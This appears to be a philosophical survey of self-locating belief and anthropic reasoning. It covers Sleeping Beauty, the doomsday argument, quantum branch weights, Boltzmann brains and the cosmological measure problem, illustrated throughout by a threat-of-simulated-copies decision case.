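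People who answer 1/2 ("halfers") can point out that Beauty was 50% confident in heads on Sunday and already knew that she would wake, so she seems to learn nothing by waking. But if somebody then tells her that it is Monday, she can rule out the Tuesday awakening. That leaves probabilities of 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, so her confidence in heads should rise to 2/3. This is a problem for halfers because the experimenters can wait until Monday night to toss the coin, and Beauty would be 2/3 confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads.

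Thomas discusses two ways for halfers to respond. David Lewis claimed that once Beauty learns it is Monday, she has evidence that exempts her from following the chances. Thomas finds this hard to justify, since her knowledge on Monday is so similar in structure to her knowledge on Sunday. "Double halfers" keep her credence in heads at 1/2 throughout, but then she doesn't update by Bayes' rule when she learns what day it is.

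People who answer 1/3 ("thirders") avoid this problem, because removing Tuesday leaves heads and tails equally likely. But on Sunday their Beauty is 50% confident in heads while knowing that she will rationally be 33% confident the next morning. This violates Reflection, the principle that your credence should match the rational credence you expect to have later. Dogramaci and colleagues cite unpublished work by Roger White on how thirders can manipulate their own beliefs. For example, a thirder who wanted to feel sure that a coin had landed tails could arrange to be woken a thousand times if it did, with memory loss in between.

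Violating Reflection seems less serious than distrusting a fair coin, since Beauty has to lose track of the date before it happens.

### Doomsday and the bystanders

Self-sampling makes Beauty exactly 1/2 confident in heads on waking only if her awakenings are the only centers. Dogramaci and colleagues show that if her Sunday self counts too, the heads world has two centers and the tails world three, so on waking she should be 3/7 confident in heads. On Sunday, before the experiment begins, she should be 3/5 confident. Adding more centers that aren't awakenings to both worlds moves her confidence on waking toward 1/3.

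The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to human history. In Thomas's version, humanity is equally likely to die out early, after 100 billion people have lived, or late, after 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth. Under self-sampling, you are a million times more likely to be that person if humanity dies out early, so you should think early extinction a million times more likely than late. Isaacs and colleagues describe a doomsday device with a known one-in-a-million chance of going off. If humanity would otherwise spread through the universe for a billion years, self-sampling makes you nearly certain that the device will go off.

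Self-indication blocks the argument. Exactly one center in each world fits your evidence, so the odds between the worlds stay even. But self-indication also implies that before you learned your place in the order, you should have been almost certain of a late end. Thomas doesn't find this troubling, because hardly anyone is ever that ignorant of who they are.

Sensitivity to outsiders also affects the coin case. Suppose some bystanders exist however the coin lands, and the agent knows it isn't one of them. They make no difference under self-indication, but under self-sampling they raise the probability of tails, because the original and its copies make up a larger share of the tails world. With eleven bystanders the agent should still refuse, but with twelve it should comply. With eight billion, its probability of being the original is about 0.02, as under self-indication. Isaacs and colleagues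 ask whether self-samplers should count pangolins, ants or supercomputers. The answer matters here because counting twelve of them would be enough to reverse the choice.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of which class to count does no harm if the class is large enough. They multiply the probability that someone exactly like you exists by the probability of picking that person at random from everyone in the class. In their example, Alice is Welsh and has no idea how many people live in Wales or the United States. A larger Welsh population makes it more likely that someone like her exists, but a larger total population makes it less likely that she is picked at random. The product depends only on the Welsh share of the total. If she initially thinks every share is equally likely, her confidence that Wales is the larger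 country should rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

Brewer and colleagues argue that if Alice widens the class to the United Kingdom and North America, she only splits the Welsh share into a product of other shares. They support the general claim with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory for later. In the coin case, the answer does converge as the class grows, but to a different choice from the one the agent would make if it counted only its own copies.

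### The presumptuous philosopher

Self-indication gives more probability to worlds with more observers, without limit. Bostrom illustrates this with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two equally supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

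Self-sampling can also favor larger worlds when there might have been no observers at all, but the effect is limited. Suppose each universe has a one in ten chance of containing a single observer and is otherwise empty. In the model of Isaacs and colleagues, your existence then multiplies the odds of four universes rather than one by about 3.4 under self-sampling and by 4 under self-indication. As the number of universes grows, the self-sampling factor never exceeds 10, while the self-indication factor equals the number of universes.

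Isaacs and colleagues aren't happy with what self-indication implies but don't consider that a decisive objection. They see some sense in the idea that you are more likely to be one of the people if there are more people. The refuse-or-comply case shows why others resist self-indication. If somebody threatens to run a billion simulations, then under self-indication the agent should comply even if the chance that they will do it is only one in fifty million, because the expected number of copies is still twenty. Whoever makes the threat can always make up for its implausibility by naming a larger number. With infinite populations, counting copies no longer gives a definite comparison.

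### Where should the known chance apply?

Much of the dispute is about when the agent should be 50% confident in a fair coin. The draft by Dogramaci and colleagues contains a general result about this. Consider four demands on a prior:

1. It gives heads and tails 1/2 each, before any evidence about oneself.
2. It still gives them 1/2 each on the supposition that today is the day before the toss.
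3. It gives every center some probability.
4. "I exist" has no more bearing on what the world is like than "someone exists".

The Sleeping Beauty problem, with the coin tossed on Monday night, shows that no prior can meet all four demands. Somebody wakes however the coin lands, so by the first and fourth demands Beauty should be 50% confident in heads when she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she wakes only on Monday, so she gives heads and Monday the full 50%. If it lands tails, she wakes on both days, and by the third demand she must give Tuesday some of the other 50%, which leaves less than 50% for tails and Monday. Given that it is Monday, heads is then more likely than tails, which violates the second demand. A similar case rules out the principle that "I see green" is no more informative about the world than "someone sees green".

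Self-sampling drops the second demand, and self-indication drops the fourth. Dogramaci and colleagues point out that one can drop the first instead. In the coin case, an agent could start with a prior of 1/101 for heads and 100/101 for tails, then apply self-sampling. This would give the same answers as self-indication without a null center. So we can infer little from the choice of rule until we also know the prior over worlds that goes with it.

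Thomas builds an account on the second demand. He holds that known chances should fix your credences when your evidence leaves at most one center in each world, as it ordinarily seems to. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, only one center is left in each world, so she should be 50% confident in heads. The same holds if she instead learns that either the coin landed heads and it is Monday, or it landed tails and it is Tuesday. If she updates by Bayes' rule, she must have started with the same credence in the heads awakening as in each of the tails awakenings, so her credence in heads before learning either fact must have been 1/3.

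This derivation implies equal weighting without assuming it. But it relies on the same kind of step as the third premise in Elga's argument about Al, so anyone who sided with Adlam there can reject the step here too.

Under Thomas's general formula, your credence that you are an F, given that you are a G, should be the expected number of Gs that are F divided by the expected number of Gs. In the coin case, the expected number of originals is 1 and the expected number of centers is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, so the agent's probability of being the original is 1/50.5. Self-sampling instead averages the original's share of the centers in each world, which gives (1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.505.

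In a large enough universe, there may be distant duplicates of you and everything around you, in which case your evidence never singles out one center in each world. Thomas's formula would then make you favor worlds with more duplicates, beyond what the chances support. Thomas accepts this drawback. It doesn't arise for ordinary coin tosses, since they don't affect how many duplicates you have. Thomas's account also covers only cases with known chances, and a choice between two theories of physics may not be one of them.

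Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, treat chances within a theory differently from the choice between theories. When a theory gives probabilities to several possible universes, they argue that you should weight each universe's probability by the number of observers in it who share your present state of mind. In their example, one universe has probability 1/3 and contains one such observer, who is about to have a heart attack. Another has probability 2/3 and contains two, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. In a long list of universes drawn with these probabilities, three in every five matching observers have heart attacks, so by their rule your risk is 60%. Drawing a universe first, and then picking one of its matching observers at random, would give 67%.

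They argue that reasoning this way maximizes the expected fraction of observers who reach correct conclusions. But counting every observer's success equally already weights the observers equally, as do the averages over copies discussed earlier.

Azhar and colleagues deny that this commits them to self-indication, because they don't give a theory a higher prior for predicting more observers. They call the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion a "patent absurdity". The agent's choice therefore depends on whether the possibilities belong to one theory or to rival theories. If one theory describes the coin toss in the refuse-or-comply case, the agent should weight tails by its hundred centers and comply. If "no simulations" and "99 simulations" are rival theories with equal priors, it should give each 50% and refuse. Yet one could combine the rivals into a single theory with an unknown setting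 and give each setting a probability of one half, and then the agent should comply.

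## Can some copies count for more than others?

Self-sampling and self-indication differ in how they compare worlds, but both give equal weight to every copy within a world. In the refuse-or-comply case, the agent should refuse if the original's weight is more than 9.9 times that of each simulated copy. Quantum mechanics may provide a physical quantity that differs between copies. Such a quantity would be the best justification for a ratio like this, because agents who agreed about the world would then also agree about the weights.

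### Weights from quantum branches

On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens. The universe splits into branches, each with one result and a copy of the experimenter. Each branch also has an amplitude, and under the Born rule of textbook quantum mechanics, the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of that result. But if every result happens, it is unclear what the experimenter could be uncertain about.

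Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, answer that experimenters are uncertain which branch they are on. With realistic equipment, the branches separate in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought. So for a short period the copies exist and none knows the result.

Equal weighting gives the wrong answer when an observer hasn't yet seen the result of a measurement. Suppose Alice's device measures a particle that has equal amplitudes for "up" and "down", and she doesn't look at the result. If the result is up, Bob's device then measures a second particle of the same kind. There are now three branches. Alice's result is up in two of them, which have a squared amplitude of 1/4 each, and down in the third, which has a squared amplitude of 1/2. If Alice weights her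 three copies equally, she should be 1/3 confident in "down". The Born rule gives 1/2, and experiments bear out the Born rule, so equal weighting would make the experimental results evidence against many worlds. It would also make Alice's confidence in "down" drop from 1/2 to 1/3 when Bob's device operates, although nothing has happened to her or her device.

Sebens and Carroll replace equal weighting with a separability principle. Under this principle, your credence in being one of several observers with identical experiences shouldn't depend on the state of the rest of the universe, as long as the rest contains no further copies of you. For a measurement, they take this to mean that an observer's credences about a result should depend only on the combined state of the observer and the detector that recorded it.

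This is enough to derive the Born rule. Start with two results of equal amplitude, and add a screen that shows a heart for "up" and a diamond for "down". Now compare this with a setup in which the screen has the opposite wiring:

1. Alice and her detector are in the same combined state in both setups, so her confidence in "down" must be the same in both.
2. Alice and the screen are also in the same combined state in both setups, so her confidence in the heart must be the same in both.
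3. The heart accompanies "up" in the original setup and "down" in the rewired one.

In the original setup, her confidence in "up" equals her confidence in the heart. Her confidence in the heart is the same after the rewiring, when it equals her confidence in "down". Her confidence in "down" is also the same in both setups. So in the original setup she is equally confident in "up" and "down", and each confidence must be 1/2.

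Step 2 fails when the amplitudes are unequal, because rewiring the screen would change the amplitude that goes with the heart. In this case, Sebens and Carroll use extra screens to divide the larger branch into parts with the same amplitude as the smaller one. If "up" has a squared amplitude of 2/3 and "down" has 1/3, this produces three branches of equal amplitude, two of them with "up", so Alice's confidence in "up" should be 2/3.

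For ordinary duplicates, Sebens and Carroll strengthen the principle so that the places and times of the relevant parts of the universe don't matter either. If we swap Dr. Evil's battlestation with a physically identical replica, the universe is just as it was before, so he must be as confident of being in one as in the other. They acknowledge that such a quick proof "may cause you to doubt the principle".

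Their general rule weights each copy by the squared amplitude of its branch, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose Sleeping Beauty's experimenters measure a particle instead of tossing a coin, and wake her on Monday and Tuesday if the result is "up" but only on Monday if it is "down". All three awakenings have a squared amplitude of 1/2, so each gets a weight of 1/3. But if "up" leads to a further measurement that decides whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday, those two awakenings are on separate branches and get 1/4 each, while the awakening after "down" gets 1/2.

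In the refuse-or-comply case, then, amplitudes matter only if the copies are on different branches. If the original is alone on one branch and the 99 simulated copies share another, the original should refuse when its branch has a squared amplitude above about 0.91. If all hundred are on the same branch, the amplitudes cancel out, and the argument supports equal weights only if the copies are *physically* identical. Swapping a living brain with a computer changes the universe, so the argument doesn't determine the relative weights of a living original and its simulations.

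Sebens and Carroll call their derivation provisional. Alice has to ignore Bob's measurement even though it increases the number of her copies from two to three. But they don't let Dr. Evil ignore a new duplicate on Neptune. They argue that if Dr. Evil's existing copies kept their weights, the new duplicate would get zero, whereas no copy gets zero when a branch splits. This explains why the principle is consistent in the quantum case, but not why it is true, because the instruction to disregard Bob's particle is a claim about rational belief, not a physical fact like the amplitudes.

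### Weights as an assumption to test

One could choose weights for copies on the same branch and see how well they fit the evidence. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, propose this for cosmology. In a large enough universe, many places may contain exactly the same records that humanity has. A theory can predict how many such places there are but not which one is ours. Srednicki and Hartle therefore add a "xerographic distribution", which gives the probability, for each copy, that we are that copy. They call a theory together with such a distribution a framework, and argue that observations test the two jointly. They find equal weights natural but no better supported by observation than unequal ones.

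Their main illustration is a toy universe that goes through a hundred cycles, each red or blue, with one observer in each. One theory says that every cycle is red, the other says that only ten are, and we see red. If we are equally likely to be any of the observers, seeing red favors the all-red theory by ten to one. If we are certain to be one of the observers who see red, both theories predict what we see, so we learn nothing about which is true. We can also compare the two distributions while assuming the ten-red theory. Seeing red then favors the distribution on which we were certain to see red, again by ten to one.

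Azhar and colleagues object that one can rescue almost any theory this way. We measure the background radiation from the early universe at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. Suppose someone wants a theory to predict 5 degrees for the next measurement. In a large enough universe, some observers who have been just like us until now will measure 5, and putting all the weight on them makes 5 the theory's prediction. Azhar and colleagues compare this with a million people who each flip a coin 20 times. Somebody will probably get 20 heads in a row, but each person should still think it very unlikely that they will.

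Srednicki and Hartle could reply that scientists also value simplicity and economy, so weights contrived to save a theory should start with a low prior. That seems reasonable, but the prior over weights then needs its own justification. Suppose the agent in the refuse-or-comply case is unsure whether all copies weigh the same or the original weighs 100 times as much as each of the others. It should refuse if it is more than about 16% confident in the unequal weights.

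The agent can't use observation to choose between equal and unequal weights before it acts, because all hundred copies have the same evidence. If each copy later found out which one it was, the original would have evidence of about 50 to 1 for the unequal weights, while every simulated copy would have evidence of about 2 to 1 for the equal ones. *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015), a later essay that also uses the xerographic distribution, assumes equal weights throughout.

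### Humans and Jovians

The case for leaving the weights open began with an objection to the assumption that we are typical. Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, imagine two theories about life in the solar system. One predicts a vast population of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere, and the other predicts none. If we must be typical of the solar system's intelligent beings, we should reject the first theory without looking for Jovians. In Carroll's version, from *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), the theories start out equally likely and Jovians, if they exist, make up over 99% of the population, so we would end up less than 1% confident that they exist.

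Hartle and Srednicki use the term "selection fallacy" for calculating as if a physical process had picked us at random from some group. They point out that they are both human and that nobody should treat this as two independent draws from the population of the solar system.

There are two ways to resist this conclusion while keeping equal weights. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), adopt self-indication, under which the theory with more observers gains exactly as much from its larger population as it loses from making humans rare. Azhar and colleagues instead limit equal weighting to observers in the same state of mind. We already know we aren't Jovians, so under their rule we never compare ourselves with Jovians. They agree that the original argument is absurd, and compare it to concluding that we are probably single-celled organisms because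 most life on Earth is single-celled.

They then change the story so that equal weighting does apply. A "jovian" is now a person on Earth with a gene that has no noticeable effects. One theory predicts 100 million people without the gene and 100 billion with it, and the other predicts only the 100 million without it. You catch a disease, and your doctor, who believes the first theory, gives you a drug that cures carriers in three days but gives everyone else a rash for a month. You get the rash, which had a probability of 1/1001 under the first theory and was certain under the second, so you have strong evidence that there are no carriers.

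This seems right, but it depends on not favoring the more populous theory beforehand. Under self-indication, you would have started with odds 1,001 times more favorable to the first theory, and the rash would only have canceled that advantage.

Azhar and colleagues also answer the charge of a selection fallacy with a thought experiment. Experimenters make five clones of a sleeping man, destroy the original and put the clones in rooms numbered by order of creation. Each clone also gets a number from 1 to 5 by a random draw. The clones bet on both numbers, losing $1 for a wrong guess and winning $10 for a right one. If the experimenters repeat this with every clone for 100 rounds, 99.77% of the final population will have made money on the creation numbers, and the same percentage will have made money on the random ones. If the experimenters labeled the two sequences X and Y, no clone could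 work out which one came from the random draws.

The 99.77% figure again depends on counting every clone equally, but the clones' inability to tell the sequences apart is harder to dismiss. Still, nobody drew the creation numbers at random, and for Adlam this distinguishes them from random draws even if the records look alike.

### Boltzmann brains

Cosmology also gives the strongest reason to abandon equal weights. If the universe expands forever, it will become almost empty but stay slightly above absolute zero. Random fluctuations will then occasionally assemble particles into complicated arrangements. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms this way, usually lasting only a moment, with memories of a life that never happened. The chance of one forming at any given time is extremely small, but Azhar and colleagues note that in the standard cosmological model, with a stable vacuum and an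 endless future, such brains would outnumber ordinary observers by an infinite factor. Some of them would have exactly your present experiences and apparent memories.

If Boltzmann brains greatly outnumber ordinary observers in your state of mind, equal weighting makes you almost certain that you are one. But then your memories of telescopes and physics lectures arose by chance, and you have no reason to believe the cosmology that led you to this conclusion. Carroll calls theories of this kind cognitively unstable, meaning that nobody could be justified in believing them even if they were true.

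Azhar and colleagues keep equal weights and reject such theories. They admit that they can't show the theories to be false, but argue that science would be impossible if they were true. A Boltzmann brain would almost certainly see its surroundings dissolve within a second, so waiting a second might provide evidence against the theories. The physicist Don Page argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule them out, but Azhar and colleagues doubt that a Boltzmann brain could trust itself to follow the reasoning. Srednicki and Hartle would instead keep the theories and choose a xerographic distribution that puts all the weight on places close enough to a big bang for ordinary observers to dominate.

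Dogramaci and colleagues look for a more principled way to favor ordinary observers. They point out that equal weighting has odd consequences even without Boltzmann brains. If engineers came close to being able to put people's brains in vats, anyone confident of not being in a vat would have to expect the technology to fail or humanity to end first. They also observe that many replies to skepticism justify trusting only oneself. For example, you may have to assume that you aren't massively deceived in order to inquire into anything, but you can still inquire while thinking that most other people are.

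### A discount for the deceived

One proposal multiplies the prior probability of a deceived center by a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, relative to an undeceived center in the same world. The self-sampling version then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to the world's prior probability, while the self-indication version assigns whatever the discount removes to the null center.

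The two versions differ in the case of the green room, where a fair coin tossed after Monday decides whether the person who appears on Tuesday is deceived. With a factor of 0.1, the priors are:

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 20/44 | 1/4 |
| Heads, Tuesday (deceived) | 2/44 | 1/40 |
| Tails, Monday | 11/44 | 1/4 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 11/44 | 1/4 |
| Null center | 0 | 9/40 |
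| Probability of heads, given Monday | 20/31 | 1/2 |

Self-sampling still makes you too confident in heads on Monday. Self-indication still gives the right answer of 1/2, but it makes your probability of existing 0.55 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, even though two people exist either way. Dogramaci and colleagues prove that anyone who discounts deceived people and also respects the known chances of future tosses must sometimes let a coin affect the probability that they exist, even when it doesn't affect who exists or for how long.

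Deciding who counts as deceived is a harder problem. Suppose you sit blindfolded in a room with white walls, press a button marked "red light" and take off the blindfold. The wall looks red, as you expected. If you count as deceived whenever your experience doesn't match your surroundings, the rule discounts you, and a large enough discount should make you confident that the wall really is red.

It would be circular to define people as deceived when the credences that are rational for them are badly inaccurate, because the discount is part of an account of which credences are rational. We could avoid the circle by using the credences that would be rational *without* the discount, under equal weighting. But Boltzmann brains with our evidence would then be unsure about almost everything outside themselves, so their credences wouldn't be very inaccurate and the rule would hardly discount them.

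In the refuse-or-comply case, this last definition even favors the wrong copies. Under equal weighting, every copy is 99% confident that it is simulated. That belief is true for the 99 simulated copies and false for the original, so the definition would discount the original.

Dogramaci and colleagues mention one definition that avoids all this by favoring everyone who lives early in the universe's history. They call it a brute-force solution and don't recommend it.

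### Changing your mind by opening your eyes

The discount also causes problems in everyday situations. Suppose your eyes are closed and you know that you will see a red wall when you open them. You think there is a 1% chance that the wall only looks red because of trick lighting. Nobody is deceived yet, so the rule applies no discount. Once your eyes are open, it discounts the version of you under the trick lighting, and with a factor of 0.1 your confidence in the trick falls to about 0.1%. But you knew in advance what you would see, so you have learned nothing about the lighting. Thirders about Sleeping Beauty violate Reflection in a similar way, but only when someone tampers with a memory, whereas here you could make yourself more confident that the lighting is normal just by deciding to look.

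One repair is to discount whole people instead of moments, so that anyone who will ever be deceived gets less weight from the start. Your confidence then stays the same when you open your eyes, but it can again conflict with known chances. Suppose Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed and with identical evidence, and a fair coin is about to be tossed. If it lands heads, both die at once. If it lands tails, both live, and Harry hallucinates a red room while Sally sees a real one. Only Harry in the tails world is discounted. If the discount factor is 0.1 and we use the self-indication version, each of them should be 20/31 confident before the toss that they are about to die, even though the chance is 1/2.

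A similar problem affects ordinary beliefs about the future. Eve knows she has a 0.000001% chance of spontaneously vaporizing. If she counts as deceived in the world where this is about to happen, the discount makes her less worried than the known chance warrants. Dogramaci and colleagues want to exempt cases like hers while still discounting Boltzmann brains, but they don't know a principled way to do it.

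### How large a discount?

Even if we knew whom to discount, we would still have to decide by how much. Suppose the simulated copies in the refuse-or-comply case count as deceived and the original doesn't. With a discount factor of d, the original's weight is 1/(1 + 99d). Refusing is better when that weight is above 1/11, which means d must be below 10/99, or about 0.101. So the agent should refuse if d is 0.1, where refusing is worth about 9.17 and complying about 9.08, but comply if d is 0.11, where refusing is worth about 8.4 and complying about 9.2. Dogramaci and colleagues use 0.1 only as an example, and their argument for *some* bias gives no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.11 or the reverse.

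The agent's choice also depends on the number of simulated copies, n. It should refuse when n × d is less than 10. If d is 0.1, the agent would be indifferent with 100 copies and would comply with 101.

Boltzmann brains need a much stronger discount than this. If there were a trillion trillion of them for every ordinary observer in your state of mind, you could be 99% confident of being ordinary only if you weighted each Boltzmann brain by a factor of about 10⁻²⁶ or less. If the ratio were infinite, no fixed factor would be enough. And if the agent applied a factor of 10⁻²⁶ to simulated copies too, it should refuse even if there were a hundred trillion trillion of them.

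## Can there be a distribution over infinitely many copies?

The refuse-or-comply case has a hundred copies, but the universe may contain infinitely many. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) sets infinite populations aside when introducing self-sampling, but notes that the cosmological theories most favored at the time describe an infinite world. In such a world, anything with a fixed chance, however small, of arising in a region of a given size should arise infinitely often. That includes a laboratory with one original and 99 simulated copies. An agent in this position shares its experiences with infinitely many originals and infinitely many simulated copies, so it can't find the originals' weight by dividing the number of originals by the total.

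### Why the weights can't be equal

If the number of copies is countably infinite, so that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out, no countably additive distribution gives every copy the same weight. The weights must add up to 1, but equal positive weights add up to more than 1 and zero weights add up to 0. This difficulty already arises for Weatherson's Morgan, who has infinitely many duplicates.

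An infinite set can have a uniform distribution. For example, we can pick a point at random from the line between 0 and 1, even though each point has probability zero. Kerkvliet and Meester (2014), in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers*, explain that countable additivity only forces countable sets of these points to have probability zero. Half the line contains uncountably many points, so it can have probability 1/2. But every group of copies is countable, so if each copy had probability zero, every group would too.

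Unequal weights can avoid the problem, but then some copies have to count for more than others. For example, the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. For a similar reason, the proof doesn't rule out the universal distribution, which favors whatever shorter computer programs can produce.

### Giving up countable additivity

The statistician Bruno de Finetti suggested requiring additivity only for finitely many groups at a time. Each copy still has a weight of zero, but an infinite group of copies can have a positive weight. The obvious choice for that weight is the group's natural density, the limit of its share of the first n copies as n grows. The even-numbered copies, for instance, get a total weight of 1/2.

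The agent can then calculate expected values again, but only by group. In the refuse-or-comply case, summing each copy's weight times its reward gives zero for both acts. But if the originals as a group have a weight of 1/2, refusing is worth 100 × 1/2 = 50.

Some groups have no natural density. For example, originals could occupy rooms 1 to 99, simulated copies rooms 100 to 9,999, originals rooms 10,000 to 999,999, and so on, with each block a hundred times as long as the last. The originals' share of the rooms counted so far is 1/101 at the end of every block of simulated copies and about 100/101 at the end of every block of originals, so it has no limit. Finitely additive distributions that agree with natural density wherever it exists can give such a group different weights. The agent should comply if the originals' weight is 1/101 and refuse if it is 100/101.

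Kerkvliet and Meester reduce the disagreement by adding a requirement. They start with a group that has a natural density, such as the even-numbered rooms, and renumber its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. They then keep only the members whose new numbers belong to a second group. The weight of the members kept should be the first group's weight times the second's. Together with two technical conditions, this requirement fixes the weights of many groups that have no natural density. It gives the originals in the blocks a weight of 1/2.

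Other groups still have no definite weight. A distribution can cover all of them, but Kerkvliet and Meester note that proving this requires some version of the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain sets exist without showing how to construct them. The proof therefore doesn't supply a distribution anyone could calculate with. An agent only needs weights for groups whose rewards differ, so this is less of a problem than it may seem.

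*Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) gives each ticket in an infinite fair lottery the same infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. In one version, the probability of a set of tickets matches the set's limiting share of the first n tickets whenever that limit exists. Like natural density, this probability depends on how we number the tickets.

### Listing the same copies in another order

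Copies, unlike whole numbers, have no standard order, so the originals' share depends on how we list them. If we alternate originals and simulated copies, the originals' share tends to 1/2, so refusing is worth 50, complying is worth 5, and the agent should refuse. If we list 99 simulated copies after each original, the share tends to 1/100, and the agent should comply, as it would with a hundred copies of equal weight. Both lists contain every copy exactly once, because neither kind ever runs out. Guth makes the same point with whole numbers in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. Half of them are odd in the usual order, but two thirds are odd in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on.

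Dorr and Arntzenius argue against requiring weights that don't depend on any ordering. Their example is an infinite chessboard of black and white houses, each with one person born in it. You can link everybody in an endless chain in which every third person lives in a black house. If order is irrelevant, you should be equally confident that your own house is black, that the next person's is, and that the one after that is. Exactly one of the three is black, so your confidence should be 1/3. But linking the same people in a chain with a black house in every fourth place would make it 1/4. You can keep the requirement only if you are certain that there aren't infinitely many observers, which Dorr and Arntzenius consider a decisive reason to drop it.

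Comparing total rewards doesn't help either. If everybody switches from refusing to complying, each original loses 100 and each simulated copy gains 10. The running total of these changes falls by 90 with every pair in the first list but rises by 890 with every hundred copies in the second.

Order can matter even when the weights are countably additive, if the rewards have no upper limit. Suppose copy n has a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and a gamble earns it 2ⁿ/n if n is odd but costs it 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The expected value is

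1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

which adds up to about 0.69. Taking two negative terms after each positive one gives

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

which uses the same terms but adds up to about 0.35. An agent who could have 0.5 for certain should therefore gamble if it adds in the first order, but not if it adds in the second. By a theorem of the mathematician Bernhard Riemann, some order gives any total we like. This can't happen in the refuse-or-comply case with countably additive weights, because no reward there exceeds 100.

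### Cosmology's measure problem

Cosmologists need an ordering to make predictions. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded exponentially. In most versions, the inflating region grows faster than it decays, so it keeps producing "pocket universes" forever. Inflation has stopped in these pockets, and ours is one of them. Guth points out that the fraction of pockets with any given property is then infinity divided by infinity. To get a definite number, physicists need a rule called a measure, and the difficulty of choosing one is called the measure problem.

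We can't simply list the pockets in the order in which they form. No pocket forms in the future of another, so by relativity observers can disagree about which came first. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, describe a common alternative:

1. Choose a finite region of space and follow free-falling paths from it into the future.
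2. Stop each path when a time variable defined along it reaches a cutoff.
3. Count the events of type A and of type B in the region that the paths have swept out, and take the ratio.
4. Let the cutoff grow without limit. The limit of the ratio is the relative probability of A and B.

They expect the limit not to depend on the starting region, but it can depend crucially on the time variable.

The result also depends on which observers we count. In a toy universe from *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*, 2ⁿ pockets form at time step n, and each lasts for a long time T with observers throughout. If we count only observers who live before the cutoff, they live on average within a step or two of their pocket's formation. If we count all the observers who ever live in pockets that form before the cutoff, they live on average T/2 after their pocket's formation. The paper leaves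 open which method is right, or whether either is.

The choice of method can change whether the agent should refuse or comply. Suppose each pocket contains one original at its formation and 99 simulated copies ten steps later. Counting whole lives gives the originals a weight of 1/100, so the agent should comply. If we stop at the cutoff, only one pocket in 1,024 is old enough to contain simulations, so the originals' weight is 1,024/(1,024 + 99), or about 0.91, and the agent should refuse. The agent should comply under both methods if the delay is three steps, but the methods give different answers once it reaches four.

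Real inflation would make the effect far larger. If we use proper time, the time a clock carried along each path would show, Guth estimates that the number of pockets grows every second by a factor of e to the power 10³⁷. A simulation that starts a second after the original would then have practically no weight. Guth calls the general problem the youngness paradox. Young pockets outnumber older ones so heavily that we should be almost certain that no civilization in our pocket is even one second more advanced than ours. Dorr and Arntzenius add that on this measure almost all observers are "Boltzmann babies", which form by chance while their pocket is still hot enough to kill them.

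The scale-factor cutoff measures time by how much space has stretched. We follow each path until its distance from neighboring paths has grown by a fixed multiple. A region that inflates quickly reaches the cutoff sooner in clock time, so it no longer produces far more pockets than slower regions do. *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013* (2014) describes this cutoff as popular and free of the youngness problem.

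We could also cut off by volume, counting the observers inside a very large sphere within a pocket. This avoids favoring young pockets, but if a pocket expands forever, any patch of it eventually contains infinitely many Boltzmann brains and only finitely many ordinary observers.

The absurd predictions rule out some measures, but more than one remains. *Measure Problem for Eternal and Non-Eternal Inflation* (2010) compares four measures in a toy model. When inflation is eternal, the proper-time cutoff exponentially disfavors the kind of inflation that precedes a pocket like ours, while the scale-factor cutoff barely depends on how long that inflation lasts. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) still describes the choice of measure as arbitrary and says that predictions vary widely with it. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) says that the problem is not fully solved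 but that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. Its own model is an easier case, though, because every region ends up in the same vacuum state.

### A machine that makes observers

Olum (2012), in *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, argues that choosing a better cutoff wouldn't solve the problem. Olum proposes two axioms. First, your probabilities shouldn't change while you learn nothing and nobody's life begins or ends. Second, indistinguishable observers who are together should agree on the chances of events they can all observe.

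Suppose a machine makes three people every hour, forever, and puts them in three bedrooms of one apartment. One has a blue card in their pocket and the other two have red cards, but nobody has looked. They can talk to each other, and they know that exactly one of them has the blue card. By the second axiom, each should be 1/3 confident of having it.

The machine then closes the doors and silently rearranges the bedrooms into two-room apartments, each with one blue card and one red. It can do this because there are infinitely many people with each color, although some of those with red cards have to wait in rooms where time runs slowly. When the doors open again, the second axiom requires each person to be 1/2 confident of having the blue card. But everyone knew the plan from the start and has learned nothing since, so the first axiom keeps their confidence at 1/3, and no measure can satisfy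 both axioms.

The second axiom resembles Builes's argument that twins with the same evidence shouldn't disagree. Anyone who rejects that argument can also reject the axiom, but then loses this reason for assigning equal weights, even within a single apartment. Guth and Vanchurin instead give up the first axiom and let probabilities change as time passes.

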